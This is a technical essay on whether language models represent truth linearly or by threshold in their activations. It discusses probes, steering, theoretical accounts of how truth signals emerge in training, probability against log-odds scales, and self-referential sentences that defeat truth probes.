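# Linear and Nonlinear Representations of Truth in Language Model Activations

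## What it would mean for truth to be linear, or to have a threshold

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the preceding text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, which differ in a fairly regular way between true and false statements. A simple classifier given only these numbers can often tell "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan". In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported the best-known version of this result, a single "truth direction" that carried over from one set of facts to another. It is less clear what the classifier detects. It could be a quantity that rises with the model's confidence, or one that takes only two values. It could also be several signals that one straight line happens to capture together, or a code that no straight line describes.

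The models are transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes for non-specialists. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (small networks that work on one token at a time) process it further. Both add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is an activation. Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits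 into probabilities that add up to one.

### Reading the activations and pushing on them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays fixed. The recipe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical. Take the activation h at the last token of each statement, at one chosen layer, and subtract the average activation h̄. Then use logistic regression, on 70% of the statements, to find a vector w for which the probe score

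s = w · (h − h̄)

comes out positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The other 30% serve as the test. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so s measures how far the activation lies along w. A cheaper way to get a direction is the mean difference: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract.

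The boundary s = 0 is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions. If a hyperplane can divide the two classes, they are linearly separable. A probe can output a label or a probability, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains. It gets the probability by applying σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the score. The raw score is better for telling whether the representation changes gradually or jumps at a threshold, because σ maps a score of 5 to 0.993 and a score of 8 to 0.9997, which nearly erases the difference.

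If true and false statements used different words, a probe could tell them apart by wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this with a decoder given only the wording, and on most truth datasets the decoder stays close to the chance level of 0.5. In one case, the training statements were about cities, with and without negation, and the test statements were negated claims about Spanish–English translation. The decoder's accuracy was 0.50, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 reached 0.96 and 0.99.

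Accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers often report AUC instead, the probability that a random true item scores above a random false one. Chance is again 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.693 for a direction estimated from only fifty question-and-answer triples, so a right answer outscores a wrong one about 69% of the time.

The model's confidence is a separate quantity, and a common way to measure it is to ask the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this with a prompt that presents a statement and offers the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". If the model gives the letters probabilities p_A and p_B, its confidence in the statement is p = p_A/(p_A + p_B). A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often the statements are true, so that about 70% of the statements it gives a confidence of 0.7 are true.

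Confidence p lies between 0 and 1, while a probe score can take any value, so the two are easier to compare after converting confidence to log-odds, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at even odds, about 2.2 at a confidence of 0.90, and approach infinity as confidence approaches 1. In the A-or-B setup, the softmax denominators cancel, so ℓ is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Each logit is a dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector, so the log-odds are a linear function of that activation by construction. This doesn't imply that they are linear in the activations of earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) emphasize this gap in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The theorems that favor linear structure cover only the final layer, yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has a full explanation.

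A probe can detect a signal in the activations, but it can't show whether the model uses that signal. To test this, researchers change the activations. In steering, they add a multiple αv of some vector v to the activations while the model runs, and a plot of the output against α is called a dose-response curve. Beckmann and Queloz recount a famous case in which Anthropic researchers forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. In concept erasure, researchers instead project a vector out of the activations, so that the activations no longer vary along it, and check what the model can no longer do.

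*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the best vector for reading a property from activations need not be the best vector for steering them. Suppose someone re-expresses the activations in units that double the first coordinate, and adjusts the later layers so that the model behaves exactly as before. A steering vector with a first coordinate of 1 now needs a first coordinate of 2 to have the same effect. A probe weight of 1 on that coordinate must become 1/2 to keep the score the same. In general, a change of coordinates A turns a steering vector v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. So "the truth direction" may refer to two different objects, and a steering experiment with one doesn't automatically confirm a probing result about the other.

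The length of a direction vector matters when steering a model but not when erasing the direction. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known study of how models refuse requests, which added the full mean-difference vector to steer but used only its orientation to erase. Erasure removes every value along the direction, so it can't show whether the effect of that value is gradual or has a threshold.

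### Addition and scaling

These tools all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase whose use has grown faster than agreement about its meaning. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used it by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the phrase and called a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. A feature is roughly any property of the input that the model encodes.

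Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later decided that the wording had run two claims together. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) he separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he kept the word "linear" for the latter. A representation is linear in this sense if it has two properties:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
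- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its orientation.

Together they mean that h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each v is a feature's vector, each x is that feature's intensity, and b is a fixed offset. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to recover each intensity up to some noise, but left this out because he wasn't sure it belonged.

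Composition as addition is compatible with truth being either a dial or a switch. If truth contributes xv to the sum, the contribution adds just as well when x ranges from 0.2 to 4.6 as when x is always 3. Intensity as scaling matters for the claim that the magnitude of a truth signal tracks confidence, which means that x grows as the model becomes surer. A switch does not strictly violate intensity as scaling, but its x takes only two values, so it cannot represent degrees of confidence.

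Scaling also requires a zero point. For truth, the natural zero is even odds, with false statements on the negative side. A probe that subtracts the average activation sets its zero at the average of its training statements, which may not correspond to even odds.

The idea that magnitude means strength is often only a working assumption. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a summary for researchers, lists it as one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats it as a separate property, "scalability", on top of the weaker condition that a feature correlates with position along a direction. In its account, size and sentiment scale well. But scaling may stop at some maximum, and magnitude might mean something different for unordered categories, such as languages or animals.

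Unlike weight, truth has no obvious degrees. "Paris is in France" is not truer than "Seven is a prime number". According to Beckmann and Queloz, the size of an activation can represent the amount of a gradable property, such as weight or loudness. For properties without degrees, they interpret it as strength of representation, meaning roughly how much evidence the input gives for the property or how salient the input makes it. On that reading, a large truth score does not mean "very true". It may not mean "very confident" either, because opening a sentence with "It is a well-known fact that" might make truth more salient without changing the probability that the model would assign. Researchers would therefore need to compare truth scores with the model's confidence before using them to measure it.

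*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that encode the presence of something from features that encode a value, as when a model's activations for cities give their map coordinates. It suggests that value-coding may conflict with mathematical linearity. A model could represent a confidence of 0.7 in either way, as truth weakly present or as a stored number. Halving the vector should halve the intensity under presence-coding, but might not halve a stored number.

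### Three questions in one word

The claim that truth is "linearly represented" may mean any of three things, and confirming one does not settle the others. It may mean that a flat boundary in activation space separates true statements from false ones, that position along a direction in that space rises with the model's confidence that a statement is true, or that later layers respond in proportion to that position.

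Lee and colleagues define linear representation for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function Wh + b of the activation h predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. This tests separability when the target is the label true or false, and grading when the target is the model's log-odds, which is a much more demanding test. In their scheme, whether the model uses the representation is a separate question that only an intervention can answer.

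Whether a representation appears linear can depend on which labels the probe is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy, but black from white with only 62–75%. The lower figure alone would look like evidence of a nonlinear code. The same mistake is possible with truth, because "true in the world" and "true according to the model" are different labels wherever the model is wrong.

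Separability is a weak property, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by contrasting two notions of linear representation. The ordinary notion requires only that every positive case score higher than every negative one along some vector r. The stricter notion requires that the score r · h, with a constant allowed, be within a small distance ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent. For a yes-or-no feature, that is very nearly the definition of a switch. The stricter notion matters because if two features meet it, a single further layer can compute "both" or "either" in a form that a linear readout recovers. If the features are merely separable, with scores spread over a wide range and only a thin gap between positive and negative cases, there may be no such layer. A network would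 therefore have some reason to turn its truth signal into a switch if it has to combine truth with other yes-or-no facts, but a reason to keep the gradations if it has to hedge its answers.

Later layers can respond to a truth signal in a different form from the one in which the model stores it. Beckmann and Queloz note that activation functions act like thresholds, since a neuron passes its input on only when the input exceeds some level. Such a neuron can turn a finely graded quantity into a yes or no. Conversely, if later layers multiply the stored value by a weight, an artificial push of half strength will produce half the effect, even in a model whose own activations never take half-strength values. A straight dose-response curve is therefore much stronger evidence about how later layers use the signal than about how the model stores it.

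### Four candidate structures

Suppose the activation for a statement is h = c + xv + r, where c is a constant vector, v is the truth direction, x is the statement's position along v, and r represents everything else about the sentence. If truth is represented on a single graded axis, x increases with the model's log-odds ℓ that the statement is true, in the simplest case as x = kℓ for some positive constant k. Then x is near zero for statements the model rates about as likely to be true as false, large and positive for those it rates almost certainly true, and large and negative for those it rates almost certainly false.

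With a threshold, the score x is +a for statements on one side of a cut-off in the model's confidence and −a for those on the other. The cut-off need not be 0.5; a model might, for example, represent as true only statements to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8. Because real activations are noisy, the scores would form two narrow humps instead of two points, and the spread within each hump would be unrelated to confidence.

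Experiments that did not single out truth give no reason to presume either form. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied small models in which most connections are zero, and replaced the activations in a circuit with a step function that allows only two values. The circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy. But one part tracked the nesting of brackets with three distinct values, and others grew continuously over the length of the text. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, and allowed each feature to be only on or off. The model performed worse with these rewritten activations than with ones whose features could vary in strength, so strength does carry information the model can use.

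The signal may also need several directions, as in h = c + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + r. One direction might carry truth for statements about geography and another for arithmetic, or one might carry truth and another whether the sentence contains a "not". Each x could be graded or two-valued. The representation is still linear in Olah's sense, but one number per statement no longer captures the feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*: models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They accept that such a feature is linear in the sense that it occupies a flat subspace.

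Finally, truth may be encoded nonlinearly, so that it can't be read directly from scores along any fixed set of axes. The simplest case is encoding by vector length. Suppose the activations of true statements all have length 1, those of false statements all have length 2, and both are spread evenly over all directions. Along any axis, each class has as many positive scores as negative ones, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe that computes squared length separates the two classes perfectly.

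Codes of this type do occur in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that stored the items of a list at different magnitudes, in layers like an onion's. The smallest networks learned only this solution, while the larger ones stored items in linear subspaces, which suggests that coding by magnitude is useful mainly when a network has few dimensions.

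The length of an activation vector also affects the predictions of some transformers. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated or rescaled the activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and matched the two disturbances in size. For a small disturbance, rotation damaged next-word prediction 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. For a larger one, rescaling lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation lowered it by only 1.6. They saw different patterns in models with another type of normalization. These experiments did not concern truth, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives, for a toy model, that true sequences have shorter vectors and that a flat boundary between true and false sequences appears only after normalization.

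### Four true statements

In this example, a model gives four true statements confidences of 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99. The table shows the scores they would get under a code proportional to log-odds, a code linear in probability (3(2p − 1), where p is the confidence), and a threshold.

| Confidence | Graded in log-odds | Graded in probability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 |
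| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.94 | 3 |

Four false statements with the mirror-image confidences 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01 would have the same scores with a minus sign. Under every code, a classifier with its threshold at zero would label all eight statements correctly, and the AUC would be 1. The headline numbers from an ordinary probing experiment therefore wouldn't distinguish the columns, although they are very different ways for a model to encode its confidence.

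The strict criterion of Hänni and colleagues does distinguish the log-odds scores from the threshold scores. With targets of 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, the best linear rescaling of the log-odds scores is still off by 0.46 on the worst statement, barely better than the 0.5 error from always answering one half. The threshold scores can match the targets exactly.

Correlating the scores with confidence also helps to tell a graded signal from a threshold, but only within one class, such as the true statements. Over all eight statements, the threshold scores correlate with the log-odds at about 0.76, because true statements have both higher scores and higher confidence. Someone who saw only that figure might report a graded signal, even though the threshold score doesn't vary at all among the four true statements.

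The example also assumed a model that was never wrong. If the model is instead calibrated, with many statements at each of the eight confidence levels, 45% of those at 0.55 are false. Cutting at zero then gives 78.5% accuracy under either kind of code. The threshold code also has an AUC of 0.785, but the graded codes reach 0.88 because their mistakes cluster near the boundary, where they harm the ranking less. AUC can therefore give some information about whether a code is graded, provided the dataset, unlike a list of well-known capitals, contains many statements on which the model is unsure and sometimes wrong.

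The same is true of histograms of probe scores. If the model is almost certain about every item, a perfectly graded axis also produces two separate peaks. The middle column of scores shows that the scale matters too, since a code exactly proportional to probability appears to level off when plotted against log-odds. Dose-response curves have the reverse problem, because the softmax turns a straight line in log-odds into an S-shaped curve in probability, which is easy to mistake for a threshold.

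The predictions below therefore assume a dataset with a wide spread of confidence and an output measured in log-odds. For the two single-axis structures, the last column also assumes that later layers read the signal in its stored form.

| Structure | Histogram of probe scores | Correlation with confidence within one class | Linear against nonlinear probe | Dose-response curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
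| One graded axis | Broad, with unsure statements filling the middle | Clearly positive | No gain from a curved boundary | Steady slope over the normal range of scores |
| One axis with a threshold | Two narrow humps and a gap | About zero | No gain from a curved boundary | Flat, then a steep step, then flat |
| Several linear directions | Humps that shift or overlap on any one axis, depending on the type of statement | Differs between types of statement | A linear probe does well if it trains on all types; a curved one gains if one feature flips the sign of another | Depends on the direction pushed; some statements move and others don't |
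| Nonlinear code, such as vector length | The classes overlap on every axis | About zero on every axis, possibly strong for length itself | A curved boundary wins clearly | No consistent response to a push along a fixed direction |

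## Theory: how training could produce a truth signal, and in what form

In pretraining, a language model gets no true-or-false labels, only a loss for each token, equal to −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If pretraining still produces a truth signal, it is most likely because the signal helps with prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, describes one way it could help. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can predict that the next one is more likely to be false too.

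### The value of one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues study this in a toy world where every training text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". A fixed function g assigns each subject its correct attribute. A hidden random bit T determines whether each text is true. With probability ρ the text is true, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from the full list of attributes.

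By the time the model has to predict y′, the first pair has given T away. Suppose the model has memorized g but ignores this clue. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of just over ρ and spread the rest evenly over the list. A model that uses the clue can be certain in true texts and spread its bets evenly in false ones. As the list of attributes gets longer, the difference between the two losses approaches

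H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

the binary entropy of the share of true texts. The reason is that a random draw from a long list almost never hits the correct attribute, so y′ itself reveals T. If the model hasn't worked out T by then, its loss at y′ includes the surprise of finding out. In bits, the saving is 1 when half the texts are true, 0.72 when 80% are, and only 0.08 when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether real text clusters this way using MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Among events labeled with certainty, 2.1% were negative (marked as not having happened). Both events were negative in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected if events were independent. So one negative event raises the chance that another event in the article is negative from about 2% to about 4%,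 a much weaker tendency than in the toy world, where a wrong first attribute all but guarantees a wrong second one. The labels also record whether the article presents an event as real, so "the merger did not go through" counts as negative even when the article is telling the truth. These articles therefore don't show that false claims cluster, but the assumption is still plausible, since a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat.

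The toy model also uses "true" narrowly, for the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. If most of the training texts repeated a misconception, the misconception would count as true.

### Subtracting the expected attribute

The toy transformer has a single attention layer, which gives equal weight to every token so far, and no multilayer perceptrons. Each token has coordinates of its own in the activation: e_x is the coordinate for having read x, and u_y the coordinate for predicting y. The attention layer passes each token's vector through a matrix W, averages the results and adds the average to the residual stream. Only W changes in training, and it ends up with this structure:

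W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs, and all four coefficients are positive. So "the capital of France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts its own coordinate. "Paris" adds the coordinate of "the capital of France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". When a later token attends to both, or when y attends to x and itself, the sum of the two lines enters the residual stream:

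ζ = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y

When all four coefficients are 1, the first two terms cancel for "the capital of France, Paris", and so do the last two, so ζ = 0. For "the capital of France, Rome", nothing cancels. ζ is then −1 on France, +1 on Italy, +1 on the prediction of "Paris" and −1 on the prediction of "Rome", so its squared length is 4. The squared length is 0 for every true pair and 4 for every false pair, whatever the topic. With other positive coefficients, ζ may be nonzero for a true pair, but its squared length is always smaller than a false pair's by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

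At this stage, the common signal of truth is a length. The direction of ζ depends on the particular mistake, so it differs between France–Rome and Italy–Paris.

### From length to direction

A linear probe can't read this signal yet. In the simplest case, the whole activation at token y is

v = e_y + p₂ + ½ζ

where p₂ is a fixed vector that marks the second position, and the ½ comes from averaging over two tokens. Each term in v depends on x alone, on y alone, or on neither. Any linear score therefore has the form a(x) + b(y), plus a constant. Now take the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome and swap their attributes to get the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The two true scores add up to exactly the same total as the two false ones, because they contain the same four ingredients. No cut-off can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it. This argument holds for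 any choice of coefficients, and it proves the first half of the theorem: without normalization, no linear separator exists. The mean difference doesn't help either. It is exactly zero here, since subjects and attributes are equally common in true and false texts.

Normalization, which in the toy model divides v by its length, changes this. With all coefficients at 1, the squared length of v is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. (The written proof omits the factor of ½ at this step and so overstates the margin, but its conclusion still holds.) Before normalization, the component along p₂ is 1 in every text, so it can't distinguish true texts from false ones. Afterwards it is 1/√2, or 0.71, in true texts and 1/√3, or 0.58, in false ones. A probe that uses only this component, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every text correctly. The position vector p₂ is unrelated to truth, but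 it now works as a truth direction because normalization shrinks its component more when the rest of the activation is larger.

A signal can be nonlinear at one point in a network and linear at the next. Researchers often probe raw residual stream activations, but the layers of most current models receive a normalized copy of them. A linear probe on the raw activations could therefore miss a signal that is linearly available to the next layer.

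The toy model uses the signal to adjust how sharply it predicts y′. Attention brings the same leftover into the activation at x′. In a true text, the activation has a smaller norm, so normalization magnifies the prediction of the correct attribute. In a false text, such as "the capital of France, Rome, Churchill's nationality", the leftover still contains a prediction of "Paris" that is exactly as strong as the new prediction of "British".

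The scores here fall at two points, 0.71 and 0.58, which are the narrowest possible humps in the terms of the previous section's closing table. The toy truth variable has only two values and the model remembers every fact perfectly, so there are no degrees of confidence for the score to reflect. The result is therefore not evidence for a threshold in real models. The theorem establishes separability but not whether the signal would be graded.

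The mechanism could probably produce a graded truth signal if the model stored some facts more strongly than others. In the toy model, "France" always predicts "Paris" with strength 1. Suppose a weakly stored fact gave a strength q between 0 and 1 instead. On the prediction coordinates, the correct attribute would leave a squared length of (1 − q)² and a wrong one 1 + q², so true and false versions would lie further apart the more strongly the fact was stored. Such a score couldn't be proportional to log-odds over the whole range, though, because the component along p₂ can never exceed 1/√2, while log-odds have no maximum.

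### What happens in training, and in real models

Normalization also explains where the subtraction comes from. Because it fixes the total length, training can give "Paris" a larger share of the activation that follows "the capital of France" either by adding more of the "Paris" prediction or by removing something else. Gradient descent does both, removing the coordinate for France. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce the main structure of W, and that this structure forms even at ρ = 1, when the training data contain no false texts.

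The result at ρ = 1 did not hold when the model also learned where to attend. It learned to attend only to the current token, and no truth signal appeared. At ρ = 0.999 the signal appeared, but later than with more false texts. A trained attention layer seems to keep the comparison only if the data contains some false texts.

With all the weights trainable, 512 subjects and 99% true texts, training went through two phases. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false texts. The truth signal appeared abruptly and much later, at about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model became less sure of the correct attribute after a false first pair. Linear probes on activations from before the normalization did no better than always guessing the more common class, as the theorem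 predicts. The order of the phases makes sense, since a model can't compare an attribute with a memorized fact until it has memorized the fact, and the gain from making the comparison is only 0.08 bits per text.

The same sequence appeared in small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts and altered versions of them. The final layer of these models separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers had paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. The result shows that this co-occurrence of true with true and false with false is enough to produce a truth signal in a more standard transformer, but not that ordinary text contains enough of it.

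Evidence from large pretrained models is more mixed. Llama-3-8B gave the correct completion of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding the mean difference to its activations recovered some of the lost probability. The co-occurrence account predicts this, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would behave in much the same way.

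Researchers can check for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with checkpoints saved throughout training. The test used a probe to classify the sentences before the last one as true or false.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

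In the pretrained model, memorization and the truth signal grow together, with no long delay between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts, so the model never finishes memorizing. A more serious mismatch with the theory is that they found no sign in Pythia that normalization itself makes truth linearly separable. The signal built up gradually over many layers. This isn't very surprising, because the multilayer perceptrons in a real model are nonlinear and could compare a subject with its attribute directly, without using vector length. But it leaves the most distinctive part of the theory without support in the one pretrained model where they looked for it. The theory may still be right about the incentive. The toy world also has only one relation and no negation, so it has no bearing on the second truth dimension that experiments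 find in negated statements.

### Log-odds as the natural scale

Other theories do lead one to expect a graded signal, and they start from the output of the model. As the previous section showed, when a prompt offers A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", the log-odds between the two letters are linear in the final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extend this from one pair of words to a whole concept. Write h for the final activation and γ(y) for the fixed vector that gives word y its logit, h · γ(y). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose that this difference vector is parallel to the one for "woman" and "man", and to those of all other such pairs. Then a single vector γ̄ serves for the whole concept, and within any pair

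log-odds = α h · γ̄

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. Position along γ̄ is then graded by necessity. Moving twice as far along it changes the log-odds by twice as much, with no threshold anywhere.

The theorem assumes that a direction exists and derives its scale, which the toy model of truth left unexplained. To explain why the difference vectors should be parallel, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jiang and colleagues, traces linear structure to the next-token objective together with the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find.

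Truth fits this framework badly. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single token is responsible for "The earth is flat" being untrue, whereas changing one token is enough to turn "king" into "queen". Pairs such as "true" and "false" or "correct" and "incorrect" exist, but they are relevant only when the prompt asks whether something is true. The theorem also applies only to the final layer, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues found that true and false statements were easiest to tell apart at layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

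A separate reason to expect log-odds in earlier layers is that independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. By Bayes' rule, each piece adds one term to the prior log-odds. Layers also add their outputs to the residual stream, so a model could accumulate evidence for a statement if successive layers added to one coordinate.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, studied a task where this would be the obvious solution, but their models learned a different one. In the task, a hidden cause is either plus or minus, and each of its two effects matches it with probability p = 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. One effect gives λ = log(p/(1 − p)) of evidence, two that agree give 2λ, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, with about 4,000 parameters each, to predict the tokens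 for causes and effects.

Attention in these models averages the tokens, so two effects that agree leave the belief coordinate where one alone would. The correct log-odds in a context take five values (0, ±λ and ±2λ), but after attention the coordinate takes only three, for plus, minus and undecided. The final normalization restores most of the missing strength. The activation also records which variables the model has seen, and these components partly cancel when attention averages two of them. This shortens the activation, so normalization divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges the belief component and brings the output close to 2λ. In contexts where the researchers had withheld the two-effect cases from training, the activation shrank only 67% as much, and the output fell short of 2λ.

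This step converts length into strength, as in the toy model of truth, but here it makes a categorical code graded. A probe before the final normalization would find a switch with a neutral position, even though the same model's output reflects how much evidence there is. The models are tiny and the hidden cause isn't truth, but they give a concrete reason not to infer from a threshold signal in the middle of a network that the network lacks degrees of confidence.

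### Probability as the natural scale

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a graded code on the probability scale. They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer of such text would update a probability for each hidden state after every token. The researchers computed these probabilities exactly and fitted a linear map from the activations to the probabilities, b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the activation and b is the list of probabilities.

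For a process with three hidden states, the ideal probabilities form a fractal in a triangle. A flat, two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations reproduced it closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 before the final normalization and 0.0003 after it. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which text, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the fit didn't come from the flexibility of the linear map. In a second process, with 36 distinct belief states, no single layer contained the full pattern, but all the layers together did. A probe on one layer can therefore miss a linear code spread over several.

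Good prediction does not require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without one. The finding that trained networks do represent the beliefs linearly is therefore empirical, and it comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to generate 400,000 short documents, pushing its activations at each token in a direction set by a hidden variable with eight states. A second model, with 110 million parameters, was trained on only these documents. In its best layer, a linear map explained 49% of the variance in the probabilities computed by an ideal observer. The unexplained variance doesn't necessarily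 indicate nonlinearity, because the ideal observer had access to Gemma's exact predictions and the second model did not.

The better scale for representing truth may depend on what the model tracks. When the hidden state never changes, as with the truth of one statement, Bayes' rule only adds evidence, which is simplest in log-odds. In these experiments, the state changes from token to token, so the probability of each current state is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the previous states, which is simplest in plain probability. A text's reliability can change from one paragraph to the next, so a signal for reliability might resemble this second case.

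### Why one axis can't follow both scales

A truth axis with more than two values can't be linear in both probability and log-odds. For example, the point halfway between statements with confidences of 0.50 and 0.99 represents a confidence of 0.745 if the axis is linear in probability. If the axis is linear in log-odds, the point lies at 2.3, halfway between 0 and 4.6, and represents a confidence of 0.91. A threshold signal fits both scales equally well because it has only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points.

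Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Any softmax output has two natural coordinate systems. One is the activation h, in which log-odds are linear. The other is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors γ(y), in which mixtures of probabilities are linear. With two outcomes, coded as 0 and 1, these are exactly log-odds and probability. A straight path in one system is generally curved in the other. In a model that matches captions to images, the point halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" on a straight path in h favored a picture of a black-and-white dog. The halfway point on a straight path in the weighted average divided the probability between pictures that fit one caption or the other.

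The conflict is less strict with more than one axis. An activation can hold probability on one axis and log-odds on another, so the statements lie along a curve in the plane of those two axes. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained must do something like this, at least approximately. The beliefs can be read linearly from their final activations, and the next-token probabilities are linear in the beliefs, so these probabilities are linear in the activations. The softmax also requires the logarithms of the same probabilities, up to a shared constant, to be linear in the activations.

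In practice, only confidences near 0 or 1 clearly distinguish the two scales. If confidences are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, probability and log-odds correlate at 0.999. Even between 0.01 and 0.99 the correlation is 0.98, so a probe score that tracks one will appear to track the other. The difference is largest near certainty, where going from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds about 0.01 to the probability but 4.6 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.99.

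### Sentences about the probe itself

An argument from logic seems to rule out any kind of truth direction. It starts from the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Alfred Tarski turned this contradiction into a theorem. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) states that no consistent formal system with at least a minimum of expressive power can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences, meaning a predicate T such that T("φ") holds exactly when φ does.

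Abel Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* applies this to probes. English can describe a probe and its output, so one can give the probe the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it returns FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a mean-difference probe that was right on 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences. The probe's scores on the self-defeating sentences showed no clear pattern, though it correctly classified harmless self-referential sentences such as "This sentence is written in English."

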